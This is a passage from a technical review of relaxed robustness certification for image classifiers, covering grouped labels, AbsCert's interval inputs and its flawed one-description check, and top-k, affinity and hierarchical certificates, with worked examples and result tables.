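The true gain could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 44 percentage points. If all 12 images that timed out with exact labels are locally robust, the exact score is 39 of 50 and the two-category score is at least 45, a gain of at least 6 images. If none of the 12 is robust, and the network is coherent on all 4 images that timed out with two categories, the scores are 27 and 49, a gain of 22 images. The difference between the certified shares, 36 points, is only one possible value in this range.

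With the four categories, all nine "abstract safe" images at 2/255 could be former timeouts, so the counts at this radius don't show that even one actual label change counts as acceptable under this grouping.

Marzari and colleagues interpret the fall in timeouts, from 12 to 8 to 4, as support for their view that coarser groups make verification more scalable. The verifier did settle more images within the time limit, but the paper reports no running times, so the amount of computation saved is unknown. The counts also depend on the machine's speed and the time limit. With enough time, every timeout would disappear, and so would the part of the gain that comes from easier proofs.

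### Would random wrong labels do as well?

Merging labels can only raise the score, so the rise needs a baseline. One is a network whose wrong labels have nothing to do with the original ones. Suppose that such a network fails on an image, and that the wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other nine. With two categories, the chance that the groups tolerate it depends on the original label:

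- For a vehicle, 4 of the 9 wrong labels are acceptable: the other three vehicles and "horse".
- For an animal other than a horse, 5 of the 9 are acceptable.
- For a horse, all 9 are acceptable, because horse shares a group with every other label.

The average over the ten labels is (4 × 4 + 5 × 5 + 1 × 9)/90 = 50/90, or about 56%. The table shows the same calculation for the other groupings, using the 45 pairs that ten labels form.

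| Groups | Pairs that share a group | Chance of tolerating a random wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Exact labels | 0 of 45 | 0% |
| Four categories | 11 of 45 | 24% |
| Two categories, horse only an animal | 21 of 45 | 47% |
| Two categories, horse in both | 25 of 45 | 56% |

At 1/255, the two categories tolerated all four failures. Random labels would do this with probability (5/9)⁴, or about 9.5%. Even if the two categories tolerated only 47% of this network's failures in the long run, four out of four would still happen about one time in twenty. The four categories tolerated two of the four failures, and random labels would do at least that well about 25% of the time. Neither result is strong evidence that the network confuses similar things.

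This calculation assumes that each failing image can reach only one wrong label. A random network is less likely to be coherent if images can reach more. Two random wrong labels and the original label all fall in the same category only 25% of the time, so there is about a 0.4% chance that four such images would all pass. The result would therefore be quite convincing if each of the four images could reach two wrong labels. Marzari and colleagues don't report how many labels each image reached, but at a radius as small as 1/255, one wrong label per image seems more likely than several.

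More images fail at the larger radius, but less is known about those failures. The verifier refuted 11 images with exact labels, and the network is coherent under two categories on at least 6 of them. Random labels would give an average of 11 × 5/9, or 6.1. The published totals are also consistent with the network being coherent on all 11, which would happen less than 0.2% of the time with random labels. The number could be as low as 6 only if the verifier missed an unacceptable label on all four images that timed out with two categories. This is not very likely, but only a list of verdicts for each image could rule it out.

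Random labels are also an easy baseline to beat. Classifiers often confuse cats with dogs on unaltered photographs, and a small change to an image near the boundary between two labels will tend to push it across. A more demanding test would compare the share of mistakes that are tolerated under perturbation with the share tolerated among the network's ordinary mistakes. If, say, 80% of its ordinary mistakes stayed within the two categories, four out of four would do so about 41% of the time even if the perturbation had no special effect.

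Checking each wrong label separately would help show whether the choice of groups matters. The verifier would need only nine queries per image, or 450 for the whole test. For each image, this would produce a set of candidate labels that the analyst could compare with any grouping. There are 1,260 ways to form two groups with these sizes and one shared label (10 choices for the shared label, times 126 ways to divide the other nine into four and five). If the animal and vehicle groups scored higher than nearly all the alternatives, the network's confusions would follow that division. If many arbitrary groupings scored just as high, the rise would come from the size of the groups.

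### Counting horses as vehicles

Counting a horse as a land vehicle makes sense for an analyst who cares about transport, but it weakens the conclusion about animals and vehicles. With this grouping, a network may label a horse as a truck, or a truck as a horse, and still be judged "abstract safe". The score of 100% at 1/255 does not rule out such confusions. One of the two images that crossed a boundary between the four categories could even be a horse that the network relabelled as an airplane.

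Horse images also pass most easily. Any single wrong label is acceptable for them, so a horse image fails only if the reached labels include both a vehicle and another animal. If the 50 images were spread evenly over the ten labels, five would be horses, which is more than the number of failures at 1/255.

Because the two groups overlap, a horse image needs a separate query for each group. A single query for both would accept all ten labels, so every horse image would pass automatically. Marzari and colleagues do not describe the query they used for these images.

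Repeating the test with horse only in the animal group would fix this. Every new group would then be contained in an old one, so the score could not rise. If all four failures at 1/255 still passed, the result would be stronger evidence, because the probability of that happening with random labels is 4.7%, half the probability with the published groups.

### Fifty images and one network

In a test of 50 images, each image changes the certified share by two percentage points. If the images are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 67% for a certified share of 27 out of 50, and about 79% to 96% for 45 out of 50. These intervals cover only sampling error, not the uncertainty from timeouts. Even a perfect score is limited evidence, because a network that fails on 5% of all images would still pass all 50 about 8% of the time.

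A significance test on the difference between the two levels would not be useful. The same images appear at every level and grouping cannot lower the score, so the direction of the difference was certain in advance and only its size is uncertain.

Marzari and colleagues describe the benchmark as one from the verification competition, but they don't name the network or say how the images were chosen. Competition organizers often remove images that a network mislabels or that a simple verifier can prove robust, so readers cannot tell how close the 54% is to the network's verified robust accuracy on the whole test set.

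No independent replication seems to have appeared. Marzari reprinted the same counts in a February 2026 thesis and conceded that the method inherits the scaling problems of over-approximation. Campion and colleagues extended the theory in October 2026 but added no measurements of image classifiers. A useful replication would name its network, randomly sample several hundred test images and publish the verdict for each one. It would also help to include a network trained without regard to robustness, because a network trained for certification may make a different kind of mistake.

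### Ranking attacks on a robot

Marzari and colleagues also applied grouped outputs to a robot in Habitat, a simulator for indoor robots. The robot must follow a simulated person without colliding. Its network uses depth cameras and a person detector, and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. Because the network is a controller rather than a classifier, the researchers divided the possible speeds into classes and grouped those.

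In the first of three situations, the person walks towards the robot, which should back away. Its response is in the fully safe group if it reverses at a speed of at least 0.4 and hardly turns. The tolerated group has the same minimum reversing speed but allows any amount of turning. The other two situations have their own thresholds.

The analysts tried three changes to the camera image. The first brightens a 16 × 16 patch, up to pure white. The second perturbs all inputs within an epsilon-ball of radius 0.08. The third blacks out each pixel in a 32 × 32 patch with 30% probability, to imitate a failing sensor.

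| Situation | Bright patch | Epsilon-ball | Failed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walks towards the robot | Abstract safe | Abstract safe | Unsafe |
| Person walks away | Safe | Abstract safe | Abstract safe |
| Person approaches from behind | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The first situation is the only one where the groups separate attacks that a standard verdict would treat alike. With the fully safe group alone, all three attacks there would count as unsafe. Adding the tolerated group shows that the robot still backs away fast enough under two of them but may not under the third, which helps someone decide which fault to fix first. In the second situation, a standard verdict would already distinguish the bright patch from the other two attacks. The groups also show that the effects of those two are tolerable, but they don't rank them.

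The ranking applies only to the strengths the analysts chose. The failed-pixel patch covers four times the area of the bright patch, and a smaller failed-pixel patch might have done less harm. The failed-pixel test also uses one random pattern at a time, so a "safe" verdict for one pattern does not extend to others.

The guarantees in the robot test are probabilistic, unlike those on CIFAR-10. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, introduced the tool the analysts used for the robot, which searches for the parts of an input range where a network behaves safely. A "safe" verdict for the robot may therefore be weaker than a certificate from α,β-CROWN, which allows no exceptions within the epsilon-ball.

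## What changes when images are grouped instead of labels?

Abstraction can also be applied to the input, by grouping images before the network receives them. The labels stay exact, so a change from "cat" to "dog" counts as a failure again. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verified Training for Robust Image Classifications via Abstraction*, train classifiers this way and report that their best one is provably correct on 86% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 16/255, more than twice the share that leading methods of 2026 certify at half the radius. However, their check runs the network on only one of the many inputs that a changed image can produce, so the 86% is the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

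### From pixel values to intervals

The tool, AbsCert, scales pixel values to between −1 and 1 and divides this range into intervals of equal width d. The network has two input neurons per pixel value, which receive the lower and upper ends of the interval containing that value. The other layers and the training procedure are standard.

If two images have the same interval at every pixel, the network receives identical numbers and must give them the same label. Images that share the same intervals therefore count as perturbations of one another, and the classifier is robust to these perturbations by construction, even if it is untrained and has random weights.

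Epsilon-balls are harder, because they can straddle the interval boundaries. Let d = 0.5, which gives four intervals, and let ε = 0.1. Three pixels then behave as follows:

| Pixel value | Range after perturbation | Intervals it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.5, or 0.5 to 1 |
| −0.05 | −0.15 to 0.05 | −0.5 to 0, or 0 to 0.5 |

The first pixel stays in its interval whatever an attacker does. The other two can each cross a boundary, so an image made of these three pixels has 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 possible interval descriptions. AbsCert requires d to be at least 2ε, so each pixel can fall in at most two intervals, but an image with k pixels near a boundary still has 2^k possible descriptions.

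### How AbsCert handles a crossing

AbsCert assigns the pixel's whole range to the interval that covers most of it, or to the higher one if there is a tie. For the pixel at 0.45, the range overlaps the lower interval by 0.15 and the upper one by 0.05, so AbsCert uses the lower. It then runs the network once on the resulting description and counts the image as verified if the label is correct.

Zhang and colleagues call this check sound and complete because, they argue, the classifier is robust exactly when the network gives the correct label for every description of the epsilon-ball. That would be true if the check covered every description the ball can produce, but their algorithm returns only one.

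A one-pixel image shows the error. Suppose the network outputs "cat" for the interval from 0 to 0.5 and "dog" for every other interval. A cat image with value 0.45 passes the check. An attacker raises the value to 0.52, a change within ε. The classifier receives only 0.52, not the original 0.45. The range around 0.52 runs from 0.42 to 0.62 and lies mostly in the upper interval, so the classifier outputs "dog".

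AbsCert always picks the interval that contains the unperturbed pixel value, regardless of ε. If a pixel has value x near a boundary b, its range overlaps the upper interval by x + ε − b and the lower one by b − x + ε. The first overlap is at least as large as the second exactly when x ≥ b. The "verified" label is therefore the label of the unaltered image.

The published results fit this. For the three main convolutional networks, verified error and accuracy on unaltered images add up to exactly 100% in 26 of the 27 combinations of network, dataset and radius, and to 100.01% in the other. If the certificates were real, every correctly labelled image would be provably robust, even on MNIST at ε = 0.4.

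### When black-box verification works

Enumerating descriptions is sound if the verifier lists every description that the perturbation set can produce and runs the network on each. The labels it collects are then exactly R(x), the set of labels reached by images in the perturbation set. The verifier needs only the network's outputs, so depth and activation functions don't matter, and it doesn't have to propagate intervals through the layers.

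For the check to be both sound and complete, the network must be deterministic and receive only the image's description, and the list must contain exactly the descriptions that perturbed images can have. In an epsilon-ball, every pixel changes independently, so all combinations of reachable intervals occur. In a rotation, the pixels change together, so a list of all combinations would include descriptions that no rotated image has, and the check would still be sound but no longer complete.

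The main obstacle is the length of the list of possible descriptions. Suppose a classifier records only whether each CIFAR-10 value is dark (0 to 127) or bright (128 to 255), and each value may change by up to 2 steps. Only values from 126 to 129 can switch between dark and bright. If values were spread evenly over the scale, about 48 of the 3,072 values in an image could switch, which gives 2^48 descriptions, or about 281 trillion.

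An ordinary verifier could instead treat the crossing pixels as ranges, but it would need access to the network's internals. The inputs for the pixel at 0.45 change from (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 1), so each range must span 0.5 even though the pixel itself moves by at most 0.1 in either direction. The resulting bounds are likely to be loose.

### A certificate that does enumerate

Chen, Wu and colleagues computed a certificate of this kind in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), five years before AbsCert. Their classifier replaces each pixel with the nearest of a few fixed values before the network receives it. For every pixel, the verifier lists the fixed values that a perturbed version might be replaced with, and runs the network on all combinations. The list is exact for grey images with two fixed values, but with more fixed values it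 can include some that no perturbation reaches.

The table shows the results on 10,000 MNIST images with two fixed values. The verifier gave up on an image if the number of combinations exceeded a limit, which was 2^30 (about a billion) at the two smallest radii and between 2^25 and 2^26 at the others.

| ε | Certified | Wrong label found | Too many combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
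| 0.1 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.2 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.3 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

At ε = 0.1 this was better than the 94.18% that Chen and colleagues cite as the best earlier certificate, which came from a much more complicated method. MNIST is unusually favourable because its pixels are mostly black or white, so few lie close to the boundary. For CIFAR-10 with 300 fixed colours, the median image had about 300^276 combinations.

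### What AbsCert reported in 2023

Zhang and colleagues compared AbsCert with three methods that train networks for certification: LossLandscapeMatters, LBP&Ramp and AdvIBP. They used three convolutional networks of increasing size on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for the largest network. "Verified error" is the share of images without a certificate, and "ordinary error" is the share of unaltered images that the network mislabels.

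| Images and ε | AbsCert, verified error | AbsCert, ordinary error | LossLandscapeMatters, verified error | LossLandscapeMatters, ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.52% | 0.52% | 2.29% | 1.05% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 0.77% | 0.77% | 15.71% | 3.86% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 13.81% | 13.81% | 48.20% | 37.50% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 13.88% | 13.88% | 70.35% | 56.74% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 14.12% | 14.12% | 78.03% | 66.97% |

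AdvIBP and LossLandscapeMatters had similar verified errors. LBP&Ramp did better at the largest MNIST radius, with a verified error of 10.48%, but its public code did not support CIFAR-10. The comparison is unfair because the competing methods had to bound the network's scores over the whole epsilon-ball.

This also accounts for much of the difference in speed. AbsCert verified the largest MNIST network in 0.56 seconds, while LBP&Ramp took 337 seconds. AbsCert's time is roughly what one would expect if it ran the network once per test image. Training was also faster because AbsCert trains normally on coarse images. Each pass through the MNIST training data took 4.3 seconds, compared with 113 seconds for LossLandscapeMatters.

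Because the check treats the network as a black box, Zhang and colleagues could apply it to fully connected networks, networks with other activation functions, and four large ImageNet networks (AlexNet, VGG11, Inception V1 and ResNet18). For ResNet18, the verified error was 32.15% at 2/255 and 32.86% at 8/255. They describe the ImageNet results as competitive with the published errors of these architectures, which other researchers measured on unaltered images.

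AbsCert also tunes d. It starts with wide intervals, trains a network, measures the verified error on the test set, then narrows the intervals and repeats, keeping the network with the lowest error. Since the verified error is the ordinary error, this selects the width with the best test accuracy. This would also explain why the smallest CIFAR-10 network has the same verified error, 25.52%, at every radius from 2/255 to 8/255.

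### Later certified training on the same benchmarks

Most later methods build on interval bound propagation (IBP), which trains a network on worst-case score bounds computed from intervals. MTL-IBP, for example, minimizes

α · (loss on the interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss on an attacked image).

A larger α makes the network easier to certify but usually less accurate. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned four such methods over the whole range of this trade-off. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, which also trains the network to imitate the internal features of a teacher network trained on attacked images. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, followed by verified robust accuracy.

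| Images and ε | AbsCert, as reported in 2023 | Tuned IBP methods, highest certified | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% / 99.4% | 98.5% / 94.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 86.2% / 86.2% | 79.9% / 64.5% | 81.6% / 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 86.1% / 86.1% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 55.2% / 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | – | 39.8% / 30.7% | 43.9% / 27.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | – | – | 28.6% / 14.1% |

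The network from the 2026 verification competition is slightly better still, with 66.0% at 2/255. A difference in pixel scale cannot explain AbsCert's lead. Even if its radii refer to pixel values from −1 to 1, its 16/255 corresponds to 8/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, and it reports 85.9% there.

The teachers in De Palma's experiments give another reason for doubt. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 teacher labelled 78% of unaltered images correctly but only 42% under a strong attack. So even a network trained to resist attacks was robust on at most 42% of images, and AbsCert's networks had no such training. The teacher also shows why certified training is needed. At 2/255, it withstood the attack on 73% of images, but a verifier could certify only 1.2% of the 500 it tried, compared with 64.4% for the CC-Dist network.

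Progress has been uneven. A 2021 version of plain IBP already certified 35.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that methods of this family have stalled at large radii. De Palma notes that networks with a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change do better at those radii. *CTBench*, a 2025 benchmark, found that much of the claimed advantage of newer methods disappears when the older ones are tuned equally well. The tuned figures are still somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's habit of tuning on the test set. When they tuned on separate images, the results at 2/255 were always worse.

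A genuine black-box certificate would still be valuable because verification is slow. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. A shorter time limit reduced this to 208 hours and left the comparison unchanged. Ladner and colleagues call complete verification a major computational bottleneck for further progress.

### What the certificate covers, and what coarse images cost

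Even with full enumeration, a certificate would apply only to the network combined with its coarse input step, not to a network that takes exact pixel values. Whoever deploys the classifier would have to keep that step, but AbsCert's networks cannot run without it anyway, since they take two numbers per pixel value as input. This limits what the certificate covers but is not a flaw, because the combined system is the one that would be used.

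Grouping brightness values into intervals loses detail. With four intervals, each covers about 64 steps of the 0-to-255 scale, so a cat with brightness 70 disappears in front of a wall with brightness 120 because both fall into the same interval. Two pixels at 127 and 128 fall into different intervals, even though they look identical to a person.

Zhang and colleagues do not tabulate results for the same networks trained on exact pixel values, so it is unknown how much performance was lost in their experiments by training on coarse images. Chen and colleagues measured this loss. The table shows results for networks trained on coarse images but not trained against attacks. The attack could change each CIFAR-10 value by up to 2 steps.

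| Levels per colour value | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, under attack | German traffic signs, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 46.4% | 68.7% |
| 8 | 92.3% | 28.1% | 95.4% |
| 16 | 94.2% | 13.8% | 97.2% |
| 32 | 94.8% | 6.1% | 97.4% |
| 256 (exact values) | 95.0% | 4.2% | 97.4% |

Using sixteen levels reduces accuracy by less than one percentage point on either dataset but gives little protection. Using two levels protects best but lowers accuracy by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 29 on traffic signs. Wide intervals remove detail that the network needs, but narrowing them leaves more pixels close to a boundary.

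These networks are the closest available comparison for AbsCert, which also trains in the ordinary way on coarse images. None is robust on more than 46.4% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, where AbsCert reports 86.2%. The architectures differ, so the comparison does not establish AbsCert's true robustness. Attacking AbsCert's networks through the coarsening step would give an upper bound on that robustness.

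## How do top-k, affinity and hierarchical certificates relax robustness?

A classifier that predicts "cat" for a photograph labeled "dog" is wrong if the photograph shows only a dog, but hardly wrong if it shows both animals. Fixed label groups cannot make this distinction, because the analyst chooses them in advance and applies the same groups to every image. Several other relaxations let the tolerated labels depend on the image, usually by taking them from the network's scores.

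### Relaxed top-k robustness

Researchers often measure ImageNet classifiers by top-k accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the k highest-scoring labels. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) looked for a requirement that relaxes local robustness in the same way.

T_k(x) denotes the k labels with the highest scores at image x. Top-k robustness, which requires T_k to stay the same over the whole perturbation set, is not weaker than local robustness. Suppose the scores are 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 2.9 for "horse", and an allowed change can shift the difference between two scores by up to 1. "Dog" always keeps the highest score, so the classifier is locally robust. But "horse" can overtake "cat", which changes the top two labels, so the image fails top-2 robustness.

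Leino and Fredrikson therefore leave the size of the set open, up to a limit K. A classifier has relaxed top-K robustness at x if

there is a k ≤ K such that T_k(y) = T_k(x) for every y in P(x).

With K = 1 this is local robustness, and raising K never makes it harder to satisfy. The k labels may change order among themselves, so any of them may come first, but no label from outside can. (The published formula lets k differ from one changed image to the next. The accompanying explanation and the certificate both use a single k.)

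### Affinity robustness

Relaxed top-K robustness accepts whatever labels the network happens to score highly. If "dog" and "truck" hold the top two places throughout the perturbation set, the image passes with K = 2. To prevent this, the analyst can supply a list of affinity sets, each containing labels that the classifier may confuse with one another. Affinity robustness at x then requires that

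there is a k and an affinity set S such that T_k(x) ⊆ S, and T_k(y) = T_k(x) for every y in P(x).

If two labels share no affinity set, no allowed change can move the prediction from one to the other.

Affinity sets, like label groups, can overlap. Coherence requires all reached labels to fit in one group, and affinity robustness implies it as long as no affinity set contains every label. This follows because the label of any changed image y belongs to its top-k set T_k(y), which equals T_k(x) and is therefore contained in the affinity set S.

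The converse fails, as the earlier example shows. When "cat" and "dog" swap scores of 3 and 1 while "car" stays at 1.5, the top label is always in {cat, dog}. But "car" is second both times, so neither image has {cat, dog} as its top two. Affinity robustness requires every label in the set to beat every label outside it, while coherence requires only one label in the set to do so. Affinity robustness is therefore stricter than necessary for an analyst who cares only about the first label, but it lets the classifier output the whole set, which stays fixed under every allowed change.

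### How a bound on the scores gives a certificate

For each pair of labels j and i, let c_ji be a number such that the difference s_j − s_i changes by at most c_ji times the l2 distance between two images. Within a radius ε, the lead of j over i can shrink by at most ε·c_ji. The margin of the top k labels is the smallest lead that remains after this deduction:

m_k(x) = the minimum of s_j(x) − s_i(x) − ε·c_ji, over all j in T_k(x) and all i outside it.

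If m_k is positive, no outside label can overtake any of the top k, so T_k cannot change.

Suppose a network scores a photograph of a dog and a cat as 5.0 for "dog", 4.6 for "cat", 3.0 for "horse" and 1.0 for "truck". Let ε be 0.5 and every c_ji be 2, so one class's lead over another can shrink by up to 1.

| k | Top k labels | Lowest score inside | Highest score outside | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
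| 1 | dog | 5.0 | 4.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | dog, cat | 4.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | dog, cat, horse | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The image fails the test for local robustness but passes with K = 2, which guarantees that the label stays "dog" or "cat". The affinity certificate uses the same margins but considers only values of k for which an affinity set contains the top k labels. The image passes if {dog, cat} is an affinity set, but fails if the only sets are {dog, wolf} and {cat, lynx}, because then only k = 1 qualifies.

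Leino and Fredrikson build this test into the network as an extra output that means "reject". Its score is the highest ordinary score minus the best margin, so the network rejects an input whenever every margin is negative. Training the network to choose the right label therefore also trains it to keep its margins positive. They bound c_ji by multiplying the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance. This bound may be loose, which causes unnecessary rejections, but the check takes little longer than running the network once.

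### What relaxation gained

Leino and Fredrikson trained separate networks for each requirement and tested them at an l2 radius of 0.141 (36/255). They used CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images showing ten kinds of land use. Many EuroSAT images fit more than one label. For example, a highway may cross farmland or a river.

In the table, "certified accuracy" is the share of images for which the certified set contains the true label. Under the standard requirement, this is the same as verified robust accuracy. The last column uses the matching relaxed measure, such as top-3 accuracy.

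| Images | Requirement | Certified accuracy | Rejected | Accuracy when unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Standard | 74.9% | 20.4% | 86.2% |
| EuroSAT | Relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% | 98.7% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity: highway, river | 79.8% | 17.0% | 91.7% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity: highway, river, crops | 81.9% | 15.1% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 28.1% | 64.0% | 47.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% | 70.6% |
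| CIFAR-100 | Affinity: 20 superclasses | 32.3% | 59.9% | 52.0% |
| TinyImageNet | Standard | 21.0% | 63.9% | 34.6% |
| TinyImageNet | Relaxed top-5 | 27.7% | 44.7% | 53.7% |

In the "highway, river" list, each label has an affinity set containing that label, "highway" and "river". The next row also allows confusion between annual and permanent crops. These few exceptions recover 7 of the 16 percentage points that relaxed top-3 robustness adds on EuroSAT.

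Some of the gain is unrelated to robustness, because a longer list of labels is more likely to include the true one even on unaltered images. The scoring is also lenient because it uses the largest set when several pass for one image. The dog-and-cat photograph would therefore still count as a success for K = 3 if its true label were "horse".

Fewer rejections do not always mean more correct answers. On TinyImageNet, the rejection rate fell by 19 points, but certified accuracy rose by only 7. The share of images with a certified set that misses the true label went from 15% to 28%. (The standard figures there come from an earlier paper.)

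Training for the relaxed requirement also seems to help by itself. On CIFAR-100, the top-5 network certified a single label for 5% of the images that the standard network rejected. Training for specific affinity sets matters too. Of the images that the top-5 network certified, 22% had a set with labels from more than one superclass. Rejecting those images would raise its rejection rate to about 66%, compared with 60% for the network trained for superclasses.

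Leino and Fredrikson also tried affinity sets on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that selects one of five turning instructions. Each affinity set was a pair of neighbouring instructions, such as "left" and "hard left". Their network rejected 19.5% of inputs and took milliseconds to check a whole batch. An earlier search-based tool averaged 7.6 hours per certified point, but it looked for the largest safe radius rather than testing a fixed one.

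### Did a label hierarchy emerge by itself?

The relaxed top-5 network was trained without the CIFAR-100 superclasses, but for 78% of its certified images, the set of classes fit within a single superclass. Leino and Fredrikson conclude that the sets typically follow the hierarchy even without supervision.

The 78% overstates this, because a set with one label always fits inside a superclass. About 80% of certified images had a guarantee for a single label, and 24% had guarantees for more than one set size, so at least 56% had only a single-label guarantee and at most 44% had one for a larger set. Since 22% had a set that crosses superclasses, at most about half of the larger sets fit inside a superclass, and possibly far fewer. Half would still be well above chance, since two random CIFAR-100 labels share a superclass only 4% of the time.

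The individual sets are often sensible, whether or not they match a superclass. Some contain close relatives, such as dolphin and whale, or oak, maple, willow and pine. Others combine things that appear together. One set contains bee, butterfly and sunflower, and another contains flatfish, trout, man, woman and girl, presumably because people pose with fish they have caught. On EuroSAT, the standard network rejected 39% of highway images. The top-3 network certified 72% of those, often by pairing "highway" with the road's surroundings, such as "annual crop" or "residential buildings". A fixed hierarchy based on meaning would not group these classes.

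### Top-k certificates from randomized smoothing

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) extended the vote over noisy copies to top-k predictions in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*. They derived the radius within which a chosen label stays among the k labels with the most votes.

Let p be the chosen label's share of the votes, and let the noise have standard deviation σ. If an attacker moves the image by an l2 distance R, the share can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To push the label out of the top k, at least k rivals must catch up with it. Take the k strongest rivals, and let q_t be the combined share of the t weakest among them. That combined share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_t) + R/σ), and at least one of the t rivals has no more than the average. The chosen label therefore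 stays in the top k if, for some t from 1 to k,

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) > Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_t) + R/σ) / t.

Suppose the dog-and-cat photograph gets 48% of the votes for "dog", 42% for "cat", 6% for "horse" and 4% for "truck", with σ = 0.5. "Dog" is certain to stay in first place only up to a radius of 0.04. It stays in the top two up to 0.38, because both "cat" and "horse" would have to overtake it. "Cat" stays in the top two up to 0.34, so up to that radius the top two labels are always "dog" and "cat".

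In this example t = 1 gives the best radius. Larger values help when the rival labels have similar shares of the vote. If the chosen label has 40% and two rivals have 30% each, t = 1 gives a top-2 radius of 0.136σ and t = 2 gives 0.177σ. The chosen label stays in the top 2 unless both rivals catch up with it. Because the three shares add up to 100%, that can't happen until each label has a third.

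No method can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. In practice the shares are estimates from 100,000 noisy copies, with a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. At radius 0.5, Jia and colleagues report these certified accuracies:

| Images | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 58.8% | 67.2% | – |
| ImageNet | 46.6% | – | 57.8% | 62.8% |

*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended top-k certification to attacks that change a few pixels arbitrarily. The method hides most of the pixels in each copy of the image, as Levine and Feizi did. On ImageNet, it certified a top-3 accuracy of 69.2% against attacks that change five pixels. Converting the 2019 certificate to the same kind of attack gave only 9.0%.

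For patches, *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a simpler test from two earlier defences, PatchGuard and CBN. For each possible patch position, the verifier counts the other labels whose highest possible vote reaches the true label's lowest possible vote. If the count is below k at every position, the true label stays in the top k. The test can fail to certify a robust image, because labels that could each reach the true label's vote separately may not be able to do so together.

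All these certificates protect one named label, which in the experiments is the true one. That suits a benchmark, but the true label is unknown in deployment. The certificates also leave the other k − 1 places unconstrained. A certificate that "dog" stays in the top two allows an attacker to put "truck" first, so it does not imply coherence. Certifying every label in the top k fixes the whole set, but Leino and Fredrikson point out that this is top-k robustness again, which does not relax local robustness.

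### Adaptive hierarchical certification

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image separately. An earlier smoothing method, SegCertify, certifies a pixel's label if its share of the votes is above a threshold τ and otherwise abstains. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2024) replaces many of these abstentions with a coarser label. Suppose a pixel gets 45% of the votes for "car" and 40% for "truck". With τ = 0.75, neither label passes, but "vehicle" does because it has at least 85%.

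Their algorithm, AdaptiveCertify, needs a tree of labels, in which "bus" might belong to "vehicle" and "vehicle" to "dynamic obstacle". It then works in three steps:

1. Run the network on a few noisy copies and average its label probabilities at each pixel. The closer the top two labels are, the coarser the level assigned to that pixel.
2. Draw new noisy copies and replace each predicted label with its ancestor at the assigned level.
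3. Test whether the leading label's share exceeds τ, with a correction for testing so many pixels at once. Certify the pixel if it does and abstain if not.

The second step needs new copies because choosing the level and testing it on the same votes would invalidate the test. Each certificate holds up to an l2 radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(τ) for the whole image.

The formal guarantee holds for fixed levels, although running the algorithm on an attacked image could assign different ones. This matters little because a certified label keeps more than half the votes within the certified radius. Any label certified on the attacked image also has more than half, so some votes must count for both labels, and in a tree this means one label contains the other. An attacker may be able to turn "car" into "vehicle" or cause an abstention, but cannot turn "vehicle" into "person" (apart from the small error rate of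 the test).

Certified accuracy would reward the algorithm for giving every pixel the vaguest possible label. Anani and colleagues instead use certified information gain. A correctly certified label that covers G of the N fine labels earns

1 − log G / log N,

and a wrong label or an abstention earns nothing. The score is the average over all pixels. With 19 fine labels, as in the street scenes of the Cityscapes dataset, a fine label earns 1, a group of four earns 0.53 and a group of all 19 earns 0.

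The table compares the two methods on 200 images from each dataset, at a radius of 0.41.

| Images | Gain, SegCertify | Gain, AdaptiveCertify | Abstained, SegCertify | Abstained, AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.86 | 0.87 | 12% | 9% |
| ACDC (driving in bad conditions) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 29% | 25% |
| PASCAL-Context | 0.53 | 0.54 | 30% | 26% |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.53 | 0.56 | 31% | 25% |

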